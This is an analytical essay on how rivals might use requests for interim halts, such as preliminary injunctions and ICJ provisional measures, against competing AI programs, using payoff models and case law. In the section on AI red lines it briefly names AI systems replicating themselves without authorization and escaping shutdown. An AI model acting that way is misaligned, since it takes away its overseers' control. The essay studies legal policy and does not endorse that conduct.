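# Requests for Interim Halts as Weapons Against Rival AI Programs

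## How a request for an interim halt can hurt a rival

An interim halt is an order or agreed pause that stops an activity until a court or other body has decided a dispute about it. In national courts it is usually a preliminary injunction, which forbids or requires certain conduct until trial. International courts and tribunals have an equivalent called provisional measures. The requester is the party that asks for the halt, and the target is the party whose work would stop. The court does not decide the merits, meaning whether the target broke a rule, until it has the full evidence.

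An interim halt restricts a party before anyone has found it at fault. The usual justification is that waiting would allow damage that no later judgment could undo. But a halt can also benefit whoever requests it. A company or state that is behind in a race gains from every month that the leader is halted, and it keeps that gain even if the court eventually finds that the leader did nothing wrong. Courts and regulators have encountered the suspicion that a rival wants the delay itself in disputes over patents, medicines and construction projects, and treaty negotiators have encountered it in arms inspection.

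The problem now extends to artificial intelligence because governments are discussing prohibitions that someone would have to enforce. An AI red line is an AI behaviour or use that states or companies have agreed is never acceptable. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society began in September 2025, gives examples of uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system and social scoring of citizens. It also gives examples of behaviours, such as a system replicating itself without human authorization and a system that nobody can shut down once humans have lost control of it. A prohibited use often leaves evidence outside the developer's organization, such as a contract or a deployed product, but the behaviour of an unreleased model may be visible only on the developer's own machines. A requester who alleges dangerous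 behaviour may therefore have to make the accusation before looking for proof, with the target holding most of it.

The campaign asked governments for an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, and suggested a treaty, national regulators and an international verification body modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to develop a framework within a year and put independent oversight in place. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives his reason, that humanity must retain control over the technology. Any oversight body will have to decide what happens to an AI program between the accusation and the verdict.

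### Why the halt comes before the facts

Litigation takes months or years, and some harms are complete long before it ends. If a defendant publishes a trade secret during the suit, the court can still rule for the owner, but an order to keep the secret would be pointless. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray 2026) argues that the main reason to act early is to protect the remedies the court may want to use at the end. Publishing an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would be another clear case, since anyone could then copy them. A training run is a less clear case unless the training itself is dangerous, because the developer can usually delete or lock away the result.

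Judges make more mistakes when they rule early, because they work in a hurry from a partial record. Bray points out that the central issue in a case sometimes shifts as the litigation goes on. A judge who has publicly predicted the outcome also finds it harder to learn from what comes later, which legal scholars call lock-in.

Some procedures are faster still. Rule 65 of the US federal rules, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs*, lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order, a short emergency halt, without notice to the target. The requester must swear to specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the target can be heard. The rule also lets the judge bring the trial forward and merge it with the injunction hearing, which shortens the time a target can be restrained on an unproven claim. Beamguard notes in *Provisional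 Measures at the Crossroads* that the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, issues binding orders after a one-day hearing, sometimes while the events in dispute are still going on.

All this helps a requester with a weak case, because a claim that would probably lose at trial only has to look serious for a few days at the interim stage.

### The usual conditions

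Courts in different legal systems word the test differently but consider much the same factors: some likelihood that the requester will succeed on the merits, irreparable harm, urgency, and how the harm a refusal would do to the requester compares with the harm a halt would do to the target. Irreparable harm means damage that a later judgment or payment could not make good.

The test for granting an interim halt varies in strictness. In the United States, Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) required a requester to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The 1985 model arbitration law of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, as amended in 2006, requires only a "reasonable possibility"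 of success, but the requester's harm must substantially outweigh the target's. The International Court of Justice looks for urgency, a risk of irreparable harm, and rights that are at least plausible.

Lichtman (2007) observes in *Irreparable Benefits* that few harms are literally beyond compensation. Courts usually count a harm as irreparable because they cannot reliably put a figure on it or because the party at fault could not pay. A technology company that fears losing its lead can often claim such harm, and so can the company it wants to stop.

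*Winter* shows how much the exact threshold matters. Environmental groups had sued the US Navy over sonar exercises off southern California that they believed injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts held that plaintiffs with a strong case on the merits could win an injunction by showing only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm even if irreparable harm was likely, and that judges should defer to senior officers' professional judgment about that need. A government laboratory or defence contractor facing a request to halt an AI program would surely make the same argument. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale that lets a very strong claim make up for a lower chance of harm.

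### The Leubsdorf–Posner rule

How should a judge trade these factors against each other? In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that the standard makes most sense as an attempt to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. Judge Posner, in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), turned the argument into an inequality. Let p be the chance that the requester will win on the merits. The court should grant the halt if

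p × (requester's harm if refused) > (1 − p) × (target's harm if granted).

The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the halt, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Only irreparable harm counts on either side, because a later payment can make up for the rest.

Suppose a company asks a court to stop a competitor's training run and has a 10 percent chance of winning on the merits. It claims it will suffer 5 billion dollars of irreparable harm if the run continues, while the competitor would lose 200 million dollars from the delay. The expected harm from wrongly denying the halt is 0.1 × 5 billion, or 500 million dollars. The expected harm from wrongly granting it is 0.9 × 200 million, or 180 million dollars. A court that accepts these figures and minimizes expected harm would grant the halt, even though the company will probably lose on the merits.

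This is rational, just as it is rational to insure a house that will probably not burn. The trouble is that the requester supplies the 5 billion figure. With p at 0.1, it needs a harm of more than 1.8 billion to get its halt. If its honest estimate is 1.5 billion, it should lose, but it can win by telling the court 5 billion. The larger the number, the less the merits matter. At 5 billion, a claim with a 4 percent chance of success is enough, and at 50 billion, 0.4 percent is enough. Requesters therefore gain by exaggerating claims of catastrophe, and they gain most where the court is least able to check those claims.

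The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, feared that the machine would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls the suit "the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction" and points out that the most relevant evidence would lie inside a black hole, where nobody can observe it. If the harm is the loss of the whole planet, almost any p above zero satisfies the inequality, so the rule no longer separates good claims from bad ones. The plaintiffs had no competing collider to promote, so this problem can arise without bad faith, but a rival would have more reason to exploit it.

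Posner described the formula as a distillation of the factors that courts already weigh, not as a new legal standard, and he accepted that judges usually cannot quantify those factors. The remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes at length, went further, arguing that the variables have no single values even in theory, since each stands for a range of possible developments whose probabilities keep changing. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to let a requester supply the numbers. But requesters would still have an incentive to exaggerate, because a judge who balances "severe harm" against "some harm" in words can still give too much weight to a frightening story.

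The *Winter* threshold is one defence, because a United States federal court would refuse the request in the worked example on the ground that a 10 percent chance of success does not make success likely. The court would also refuse a request that rested on a small chance of an enormous harm, however honest the estimate. This is also a drawback for AI, because careful people consider many of the risks that red lines address improbable in any given case but intolerable if they happen.

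Lichtman proposes a different correction, which bears directly on rivals. The standard rule counts what the target loses from a wrongful halt and ignores what the requester gains from it. He would add those gains, and on the other side the target's gains from a wrongful refusal, wherever a court could not easily take them back later. The court would then grant the halt only if

p × (requester's harm + target's gain if refused) > (1 − p) × (target's harm + requester's gain if granted).

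In the training run example, suppose the requester would gain 400 million dollars of business during an undeserved halt, while the target would gain nothing comparable from a refusal. The right side then rises to 0.9 × 600 million, or 540 million dollars. Because this is more than 500 million, the court refuses the halt. The more a requester competes with its target, the harder it is to get a halt. This only partly corrects the problem, since a requester that claims 6 billion dollars instead of 5 billion wins again.

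Lichtman and Bray disagree about how much weight a judge should give the merits. Lichtman would rely mostly on them, because courts are good at judging legal arguments and bad at valuing harms. Bray thinks early predictions of the merits are too unreliable for that, and would use them only as a "negative filter" to reject requests that raise no serious question. Where the parties are rivals, Lichtman's view looks safer, since the harm estimate is the easiest figure for the requester to inflate. Bray also proposes that courts more often grant halts for a fixed period, with milestones at which they look again. This would help with rivals too, because a halt that ends after a month is much less useful to a competitor than one that lasts until judgment.

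### What a rival gains by asking

The formula describes the judge's problem. The requester has a problem of its own, which is whether filing pays.

The requester's obvious gain is delay, but a halt also burdens the target, which must pay lawyers, divert engineers and explain itself to investors while its main project stands still. A large requester can bear this longer than a small target, and Lanjouw and Lerner, in *Preliminary Injunctive Relief*, found evidence in 252 American patent suits consistent with large firms exploiting this advantage. In the case that produced Posner's formula, the requester was the world's largest distributor of medical and surgical supplies, and the target was a small maker of surgical staplers. The injunction temporarily tied the stapler company to the distributor, and the company filed for bankruptcy two months later. Posner doubted that the injunction was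 the cause, since the company was already in poor financial shape and had never asked the trial judge to lift the order. But he accepted that an injunction that may push a firm into bankruptcy does real harm, and that compensation might arrive too late to save the company.

A request can also give the requester information about its rival. To defend itself, the target may have to reveal how its system works, how far along it is and what its own tests found. In AI development, those facts can be more valuable to the requester than the delay. The requester may have to disclose information too. Lichtman notes that a patent holder who asks for a preliminary injunction may have to accept accelerated disclosure to the accused infringer, which could hurt the patent holder strategically, so asking may not be in its interest. The tactic therefore better suits a requester with few secrets of its own.

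Finally, the requester may obtain a public finding that it can use elsewhere. Even a provisional ruling shows the parties how the judge is thinking, and Bray describes how this often leads them to settle. Disputes between states have a wider audience, and Beamguard writes that governments increasingly use requests for provisional measures to draw attention to a dispute and gather international support. A statement that a claim against an AI developer is "plausible" would quickly reach customers, regulators and allied governments, most of whom would not read the caveat that the merits are still undecided.

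A simple expression puts these gains together. The expected value of filing is

V = (1 − s)[q(g − r·f) + i] − c.

Here s is the chance that an early check throws the request out, and q is the chance that a request that survives the check wins a halt. The value of a halt to the requester is g. With probability r, a granted halt later proves unfounded and the requester owes compensation f. The requester gains information worth i whether or not it wins the halt, and c is the cost of filing. The expression leaves out much, including attitudes to risk and retaliation by the target. The figures below are invented, but they still help show which rules change the decision.

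Suppose a rival has a weak case, with g = 300, q = 0.3, r = 0.8, i = 20 and c = 5, where dollar amounts are in millions. Without filters, s and f are both zero. The chance of a halt is worth 0.3 × 300 = 90, the information adds 20 and filing costs 5, so V is 105. Even if the court never granted such requests, filing would be worth 15, because the information is worth more than filing costs.

### Three kinds of filter

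Legal systems have three main ways to discourage such a request. Screening rejects weak or abusive requests before they take effect. Costs rules can make the requester pay, most importantly by requiring a bond or a promise (an "undertaking in damages") to compensate the target if the halt proves unjustified. Penalties for bad faith punish a requester who did not believe its own claim.

With compensation of f = 375, the expected payment after a grant is 0.8 × 375 = 300, which exactly cancels the gain from the halt. V falls from 105 to 15, but the rival still files to get the information.

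If screening also stops half of all such requests (s = 0.5), V falls to 5, which is small but positive. V drops below zero, to −3, only when confidentiality rules also cut the value of the information from 20 to 4. Confidentiality does not itself block requests, so it is not strictly a filter, but it decides the outcome in this example. With compensation and confidentiality but no screening, V would already be −1. With screening alone, V would be 50.

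Bray's time limits reduce g, the gain from a halt. If the 300 million is the gain from a year's halt and it builds up evenly, a one-month halt is worth 25 million, and V falls from 105 million to 22.5 million even with no other filter. A requester whose claim holds up could ask for a renewal based on new evidence.

Penalties for bad faith depend instead on the chance that a tribunal will find that the requester did not believe its claim. Such disbelief is hard to prove against a company with competent lawyers. If the chance is one in twenty for each request, a penalty of 375 reduces V by less than 19, and the rival still expects to make 86. Such penalties are attractive because an honest requester has little to fear from them.

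Compensation is less selective and can deter honest requesters too. Consider a small safety-focused company with a good claim and little to gain privately: g = 60, r = 0.2 and i = 0, with q and c as before and no screening. Without a compensation rule, V is 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13, and the company files. With f = 375, the expected compensation after a grant is 75, more than the halt is worth to the company, and V falls to −9.5. Raising q to 0.6 would lower V further, to −14, because the company expects a net loss from every halt it obtains.

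No single level of f solves this. Without the other filters, the rival stops filing only when f is above about 437, but the honest requester gives up at about 217. The honest requester gives up sooner because it carries the whole liability and receives only part of the benefit. If its request prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects pay nothing towards the bond.

A rival rich enough to post a large bond can also make the test for an interim halt easier to meet. Under the Leubsdorf–Posner rule, harm to the target counts only if it is irreparable, and Bray notes that losses the target could recover from a bond are therefore excluded. Suppose a bond would cover $150 million of the $200 million that the halted developer stands to lose. The right side of the inequality falls from $180 million to $45 million, and a claim with a 10 percent chance of success needs only $450 million of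 alleged harm instead of $1.8 billion.

### Bad faith and mixed motives

A request is in bad faith if the requester makes it for its effect on the target, without really believing the claim behind it. A request can benefit the requester without being in bad faith. A company may sincerely think that a competitor's model has crossed a red line and also welcome the prospect of a six-month lead. It may also be right, since competitors are often the people best able to recognise a dangerous result in their field, and they have a reason to look for one.

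The payoff model distinguishes the two better than talking about motives does. The table adds a rival with the same commercial interest as before but a well-founded claim. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and every row assumes q = 0.3, c = 5 and no screening.

| Requester | g | r | i | V without compensation | V with f = 375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with a weak claim | 300 | 0.8 | 20 | 105 | 15 |
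| Rival with a good claim | 300 | 0.2 | 20 | 105 | 82.5 |
| Honest requester with little private gain | 60 | 0.2 | 0 | 13 | −9.5 |

Without compensation, the two rivals have the same reason to file. Requiring compensation for unfounded halts gives them different incentives, because the rival whose halts more often turn out to be unfounded can expect to pay more. No one has to inquire into what the requester believed. But compensation is hardest on the only requester in the table with little to gain from the target's trouble. If a system relied on compensation alone, warnings about AI dangers would come mainly from competitors of whoever was causing them.

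A complainant's motive is also a poor guide to whether a court should grant the halt. If a model can copy itself out of its developer's control, the danger is the same whether the complaint comes from a rival or from a charity. But a court should take less on trust from a complainant with a commercial interest. A rival's estimate of catastrophic harm needs support from someone who does not profit from the halt, and a rival's request to see the target's files is a reason to send them to a neutral expert instead.

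## Provisional measures at the International Court of Justice

The closest existing procedure for seeking a halt to another government's AI program is a request for provisional measures at the International Court of Justice in The Hague. The 15-judge court can hear a case only where both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Dunya News' *What is the International Court of Justice?* (2026) reports that 75 countries have done so in a general declaration. The court can also hear disputes about more than 300 treaties, including the 1948 Genocide Convention. A treaty on AI red lines could likewise give the court jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty.

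A state can request provisional measures when it files its case or later, and the other side can request them too. Each request lists the measures sought. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) gives the example of Cameroon's border dispute with Nigeria. Cameroon asked the court to order the armies back to the positions they held before a Nigerian attack, and to forbid both sides from acting along the border until judgment and from hampering the gathering of evidence. The judges can grant, narrow or refuse each measure, or order one that neither side requested.

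The court's rules give requests for provisional measures priority over all other cases, because the right in dispute could disappear before judgment. *Speech of HE Mr Iwasawa Yuji* (Iwasawa, 2025), by the court's president, describes a request that Guyana made on 6 March 2025 to stop Venezuela from holding elections in territory that both claim. Guyana obtained its order on 1 May, eight weeks later, while the case it had filed in 2018 was still awaiting a final judgment.

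### The five conditions

The court grants a measure only if the request meets all of these conditions:

- **Prima facie jurisdiction.** The treaty or declaration that the requester relies on appears, at first sight, to give the court power over the case.
- **Plausibility.** The rights that the requester wants to protect are at least plausible.
- **Link.** The measure would protect those rights and not some other interest.
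- **Irreparable prejudice.** The rights face irreparable harm.
- **Urgency.** The risk is real and imminent, so the harm could happen before the final judgment.

Beamguard traces the original test to the *Anglo-Iranian Oil* case of 1951, in which the court looked only at jurisdiction and irreparable harm. In 2008 the court spelled out that the measures requested must be linked to the rights claimed, and in 2009 that those rights must be plausible.

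None of the five conditions concerns the harm that an order would do to the target. Under the Leubsdorf–Posner rule, a judge weighs that harm against the requester's, but a state can meet all five conditions without showing that the balance favours it. The court's statute lets the judges decide whether the circumstances require an order, so they can consider the target's losses but are not obliged to.

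### LaGrand and the value of asking

Lawyers argued for decades about whether states had to obey provisional measures. The English text of the statute uses soft language, and the French text differs. The court settled the question in 2001 in *LaGrand*, a case Germany brought against the United States. The United States had sentenced two German nationals to death without telling them they could ask their consulate for help, and the court ordered it to do everything it could to suspend an execution. In its judgment, the court held that its provisional measures orders are legally binding and that the United States had breached the order in this case. It also held that whenever it has jurisdiction over a case, it can rule on whether a party disobeyed an interim order in that case.

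This made requests more valuable. A state could now get a binding decision against its opponent within weeks, without proving its case. If the opponent disobeyed, the state could add a claim about that at the end of the case. John Dugard, sitting as a judge in a 2002 case between Congo and Rwanda, predicted that states would ask more often and argued that the court should become stricter in response.

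### What states asked for and what they got

Saengkrai and Yüksel tested both halves of that prediction. Their dataset covers all 164 contentious cases that states brought between 1947 and 2024. At least one party requested provisional measures in 60 of them. Saengkrai and Yüksel split these requests into the 252 separate items that the parties had listed. The court granted 38 in full and 67 in part, refused 135, and made no decision on 12. Requesters got at least part of what they wanted on about 42 percent of items. The judges also ordered 33 measures that nobody had requested.

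No state made a request in 2001 itself, so the year divides the data cleanly.

| | Before 2001 | After 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 64 |
| Share of cases with a request | 33% | 42.2% |
| Items requested per case with a request | 2.82 | 5.89 |
| Share of cases with a request in which the court ordered at least one measure | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| Measures ordered without a request | 23 | 10 |

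The rise in the share of cases with a request is not statistically significant, so the data do not establish that states ask more often. The number of items requested per case doubled, an increase that is significant at the 1 percent level, so states clearly ask for more when they make a request.

Longer lists of requested measures could explain part of the rise from 39.4 to 66.7 percent, which otherwise suggests that the court has become more generous, the opposite of what Dugard recommended. If each item had an independent 16 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 39 percent of the time in a request with 2.82 items and 64 percent of the time in a request with 5.89. This calculation exaggerates the effect because items in the same case tend to succeed or fail together. Still, a state that wants an order of some kind has a reason to ask for many measures.

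The court did become stricter after 2001 in cases that involved neither armed hostilities nor an imminent threat to human life or physical integrity. In these cases, the researchers' statistical model puts the chance of a full grant about 15 percentage points lower than before and the chance of a refusal about 30 points higher. In cases about armed hostilities, the chance of a full grant barely changed, while partial grants became about 15 points more likely. A complaint about a rival's training run would normally fall in the first group, which the court now treats most strictly. The requester could avoid that by alleging a threat to human life, and many AI red lines concern such threats.

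The partial grants suggest a way to handle disputes between rivals. In these cases the court spread the burden differently from what the requester had asked, usually by putting obligations on both parties when the requester had wanted to restrain only one. It did this 8 times before 2001 and 20 times after. If a state asked for a halt to a competitor's AI program and the court halted comparable work on both sides, the requester would gain little or no ground, so the g in the payoff expression would shrink towards zero. A state that really feared the technology would still get most of what it wanted. However, a mutual halt would be unfair if only the target was doing anything dangerous, and the court would need a way to check that both sides had stopped.

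These findings are correlational, and Saengkrai and Yüksel say they cannot show that *LaGrand* caused the changes. States now hire law firms that routinely include such requests, and they may have learned from each other that requests work. The judges may also be refusing more items because the items have become weaker. The researchers think this last explanation fits less well with the fall in measures that the court orders without being asked, because that fall does not depend on the quality of any request.

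### Tactical uses

The suspicion that states request interim orders for tactical reasons predates *LaGrand*. In 1994 the legal scholar Hugh Thirlway wrote that for about 20 years states had been starting cases to get the "short-term tactical advantage" of an interim order. Nawaf Salam, then the court's president, warned the UN General Assembly's legal committee about such requests in October 2024. In May 2025 Iwasawa told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that states should not use the procedure as a "litigation tactic to advance arguments on the merits".

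Both presidents complained that states use a fast hearing to argue their main case early, and that every such hearing delays the other cases on the court's list, of which there were 25 in May 2025. Neither accused any state of trying to cripple a rival, so their warnings are good evidence that the judges see tactical requests but weak evidence of bad faith.

The best evidence that provisional measures have been used commercially comes from the first request the court received. Britain sued Iran in 1951 over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company and won an interim order meant only to preserve the existing situation. The company then cited the order in national courts as evidence that it owned the oil when it sought an injunction to stop a cargo from moving. In 1952 the court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's case.

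A tactical request can also serve a purpose that most people would support. In 2004 the court held that the United States had to review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals on death row. Four years later, several were close to execution without that review. Mexico asked the court to interpret its old judgment and to stay five of the executions in the meantime. Mexico believed its claim, but it also chose this procedure for its effect on the United States. The court ordered the stay by seven votes to five. One dissenter objected that the real issue was compliance, not interpretation, and another called the decision a dangerous precedent, but many commentators applauded Mexico's strategy.

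Jill Goldenziel and colleagues, whom Saengkrai and Yüksel cite, report that weaker states increasingly use the court against stronger ones, as Mexico did. Large firms seemed to have the advantage in the American patent suits that Lanjouw and Lerner studied, but at the court the cost of asking is low enough for small states. A country with no leading AI lab could therefore use such a procedure against a country with several.

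### Losing the claim and winning on the order

*Ukraine v. Russia (I)* shows how far an interim order can diverge from the claim behind it. After taking control of Crimea, Russia banned the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Ukraine argued that the ban was racial discrimination under a UN convention. In April 2017 the court ordered Russia not to maintain or impose limits on the Tatar community's ability to keep its representative institutions, including the Mejlis, but Russia kept the ban.

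In its 2024 judgment the court found that Ukraine had not proved that the ban was racial discrimination, but that Russia had still broken international law by keeping the ban in place after the order. It reasoned that the obligation to obey an order does not depend on whether the underlying claim succeeds. It also found that Russia, by invading Ukraine, had breached the part of the order that required both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

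Two judges had doubts. Peter Tomka argued that the right had survived, so the measure had served its purpose. Abdulqawi Yusuf questioned the aggravation finding because he thought a duty not to aggravate a dispute should support the main measures rather than stand on its own.

Saengkrai and Yüksel conclude that the judgment in effect lowers the standard of proof. A state that expects its opponent to disobey an order can get one by showing only a plausible right and an imminent risk. It can then wait for the breach and obtain a finding of illegality at the end of the case, if the court has jurisdiction over the merits.

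The court has good reason for its rule, since an order would protect nobody if its target could ignore it whenever it expected to win. National judges also expect people to obey an injunction until a court lifts it. But only the target risks liability. If an AI developer's government let training continue during a halt, it could lose on that point even if the training proved harmless, while the state that had wrongly raised the alarm would owe nothing. Strict liability for the target would be easier to defend if the requester also carried some risk.

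### South Africa v. Israel

The best-known accusation that a state has abused the procedure came from Israel. On 29 December 2023 South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza and asked for provisional measures in the same filing. The court issued its first order on 26 January 2024. In February it refused South Africa's request for further measures to protect the city of Rafah but insisted that Israel carry out the existing ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects South Africa's Request for Urgent Measures Against Israel* (2024). Global Issues' *Gaza* (2024) reports that the court ordered new measures in March as conditions worsened, and in May told Israel to end its military operations in Rafah immediately and open the border crossing there for aid.

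At the January hearing, Israel's lawyers accused South Africa of trying to weaponize the term genocide. They pointed out that an order to stop fighting would bind only Israel, because Hamas is not a state and cannot be a party to the case. This is a serious objection to any one-sided halt. A mutual order is meant to solve this problem, but the court had no power over Hamas.

Some of Israel's supporters extend the complaint to later cases. *Israel Targeted Again at the International Court of Justice* (2026), by the American advocacy group ACLJ, applies it to Nicaragua's suit against Germany. Nicaragua argued that the risk the court had found in Gaza obliged other countries to act, and that Germany should stop selling arms to Israel. The court refused Nicaragua's request for provisional measures in 2024 but did not dismiss the case. More than two years later, Germany was still asking the judges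 to dismiss it, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

The reply to the charge of abuse is that the judges looked at the evidence and agreed with South Africa that there was a real and imminent risk. By the March order, the war had killed more than 32,000 Palestinians, according to Global Issues. *Beyond the Orders* (2025), an analysis by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, counts three orders in the case, but the court's refusal in February suggests that it was not approving whatever South Africa asked for. Saengkrai and Yüksel add that the word "abuse" assumes agreement about what provisional measures are for, and no such agreement exists. The purposes that states and judges accept have widened over time.

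The orders show that South Africa's request had a basis, but not why South Africa made it, and its reasons may have been mixed. The charge has more force when applied to how other people use the court's words. Saengkrai and Yüksel describe the orders as finding that the Palestinians' *right* to protection from genocide was plausible. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) states that the court "seemed to suggest" that the *claims* of genocide were plausible, and criticizes the scope of the test as unclear. If specialists read the same sentence in two ways, the public will probably read it in the more damaging way. The correction will also be slow, since the court does not expect to hear the main arguments until late 2029, almost six years after the first order.

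A similar case recently ended very differently for the target. In 2019, The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, and it obtained an interim order in January 2020. On 19 November 2026, the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. Velez (2026) writes in *Myanmar* that the judges found the evidence fully convincing. According to Becker and Trapp (2026) in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, this was the first time the court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. They also note that thousands of miles separate the two countries. The Gambia is close to the payoff model's honest requester, which has a sound claim and little to gain for itself. A large bond might have deterred its request.

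### How the filters performed

Prima facie jurisdiction is the hardest of the court's conditions to meet, and Sudan failed to meet it in 2025. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of breaching the Genocide Convention in relation to the Masalit, an ethnic group in Darfur, and asked for provisional measures. The Emirates had joined the convention with a reservation to the article that lets states take disputes to the court. On 5 May, the court refused the request because of that reservation (*Sudan v. United Arab Emirates*, 2025) and removed the case from its list, two months after Sudan had filed it.

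This screening was quick and took little effort, but it did not test Sudan's evidence or motives. The judges never reached the other four conditions. The Emirates were protected because they had opted out in advance through a reservation, which would have protected a guilty state equally well. If an AI treaty allowed such reservations, the states with the most advanced programs would have the strongest reason to make them.

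The court can also find at first sight that it has jurisdiction, order provisional measures, and later decide that it has no jurisdiction. Georgia won an order against Russia in 2008, and Qatar won one against the United Arab Emirates in 2018. In both cases the court decided more than two years later that it could not hear the merits. It did not say whether anyone had breached the orders in the meantime, and scholars disagree about whether it had the power to.

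The plausibility test is meant to protect the target from baseless allegations, as Judge Ronny Abraham explained in a 2006 dispute over pulp mills. The court has applied it in two ways. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2009), about whether Senegal had to prosecute or extradite Chad's former president Hissène Habré, the court required only that the right Belgium claimed rest on a possible reading of the Convention against Torture. In most recent cases the judges have also wanted some evidence that the target violated the right. They have moved back and forth between these approaches, partly in response to what the parties argued, and one group of scholars describes the test as "oscillating wildly".

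Under the first approach, any member of an AI red lines treaty would have a plausible right to see the treaty obeyed, so the condition would block almost no requests. Under the second, the requester would need evidence, most of which the target holds. The Gambia solved this problem with resolutions and reports from UN bodies, which had recorded the atrocities independently of both parties. An AI court would need similar evidence to apply the stricter test fairly, such as reports by inspectors who work for neither side.

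Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025) argues that in several recent orders the court has departed from its usual sequence of five steps and considered only the ones it found convenient. In one of these orders, the court voted 13 to 2 to reject Equatorial Guinea's request about property that France had confiscated in criminal proceedings, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin Issue 3* (2025). Skipping steps helps the court dispose of weak requests with less work, but it also makes it harder for an honest state to know what it has to prove.

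Costs rules have done nothing to discourage requests so far. Costa Rica, for example, obtained an order against Nicaragua over a disputed border area where Nicaragua was dredging and digging a canal. Nicaragua violated the order, so Costa Rica had to seek another and asked the court to make Nicaragua pay for the new proceedings. In 2015 the court accepted that Nicaragua's breach had made those proceedings necessary, but held that awarding costs would not be appropriate. Four judges disagreed in a joint declaration. Since the court would not award costs against a state that broke its order, it seems unlikely to do so against a state whose request merely failed.

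The Court has never penalised a state for an unsuccessful request. It is unclear whether a target that obeys an order and then wins on the merits can claim anything. In the payoff expression, f and the penalty for bad faith have always been zero. The main risk for the requester is that the judges dismiss the case early for an obvious lack of jurisdiction, as they did with Sudan's. Saengkrai and Yüksel observe that such a state would probably have lost on the same point later.

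A requester gains less when the target state disobeys the court's order. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts substantive non-compliance at around half of cases since 2001, and the court has few means of enforcement. The option to disobey is poor protection against misuse because it helps only targets that are willing to break the law, so a rival trying to slow a competitor would do best against a government that respects court orders.

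### The rules and requests of 2026

The court has responded to disobedience of its orders by monitoring compliance more closely. Since 2020 it has been able to appoint three judges to follow how the parties carry out an order. It later changed its rules on the compliance reports it asks parties to file. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that from 2 February 2026 the court must publish a report, or parts of it, as soon as possible unless a party objects and the judges decide to keep it confidential. The court had published Myanmar's report and The Gambia's comments on it before that date.

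Publishing compliance reports puts pressure on a state that files them on time but ignores the substance of the order. According to Völkerrechtsblog, states have always filed reports when the court told them to. But a government that had to explain publicly how it had halted an AI program might have to describe the program, so a rival would learn more by bringing the case. How much more would depend largely on how readily the judges accepted objections to publication.

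A party under investigation can also request provisional measures, as a 2026 case at another court shows. Nauru Ocean Resources, a company with a contract to explore the deep seabed, went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea during an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority, which regulates seabed mining. In *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order of 18 July, the judges unanimously told the Authority to respect due process in the inquiry and in its decision on extending the company's contract. They also told it to give the company relevant information about its procedures. An AI developer facing an international inspection could seek similar protection if the treaty gave companies access to a tribunal.

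## Requests to stop a neighbour's bridge, mills and oil wells

Construction disputes are useful for assessing the harm an interim halt does, because a bridge or an oil field has a budget and a timetable, and a later judgment or settlement often shows how strong the complaint was. Denmark, Uruguay and Ghana each had a very expensive project under way when a neighbour asked international judges to stop it. These cases help show how judges treat a target that stands to lose a great deal and may have done nothing wrong. They are not evidence of bad-faith requests, because all three neighbours had a real grievance.

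### The Great Belt bridge

In 1991 Denmark was preparing to build a suspension bridge over the main channel of the Great Belt, one of the straits that lead out of the Baltic. Vessels up to 65 metres tall would fit under it. Finnish shipyards had built drill ships and oil rigs since 1972 and had taken most of them out through this strait. Some were too tall for the bridge. Finland sued in May and asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to forbid, until it decided the case, any work that would block these vessels.

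In *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)*, the ICJ unanimously refused Finland's request to halt Denmark's bridge on 29 July 1991. It refused mainly because Denmark had assured the court that nothing would physically obstruct the channel before the end of 1994, and the judges expected to finish the case by then. The judges also saw no proof that Finland was already losing money. Finland said its shipyards could no longer bid for some contracts, but it produced no invitation to tender for a rig that would have to leave the Baltic after 1994.

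Denmark argued for a tougher test, under which Finland would first have to show a reasonable prospect of winning. The court did not adopt that test, and it made plausibility an explicit condition only 18 years later. The judges noted that Denmark accepted some right of passage and disputed only its extent, and held that provisional measures could protect a disputed right of this kind.

Denmark's assurance made a halt unnecessary, and work could continue. An AI developer could likewise promise not to release a model before a certain date, and a tribunal could aim to rule before then. But the court allowed itself almost three and a half years, and few AI developers could wait that long to release a model.

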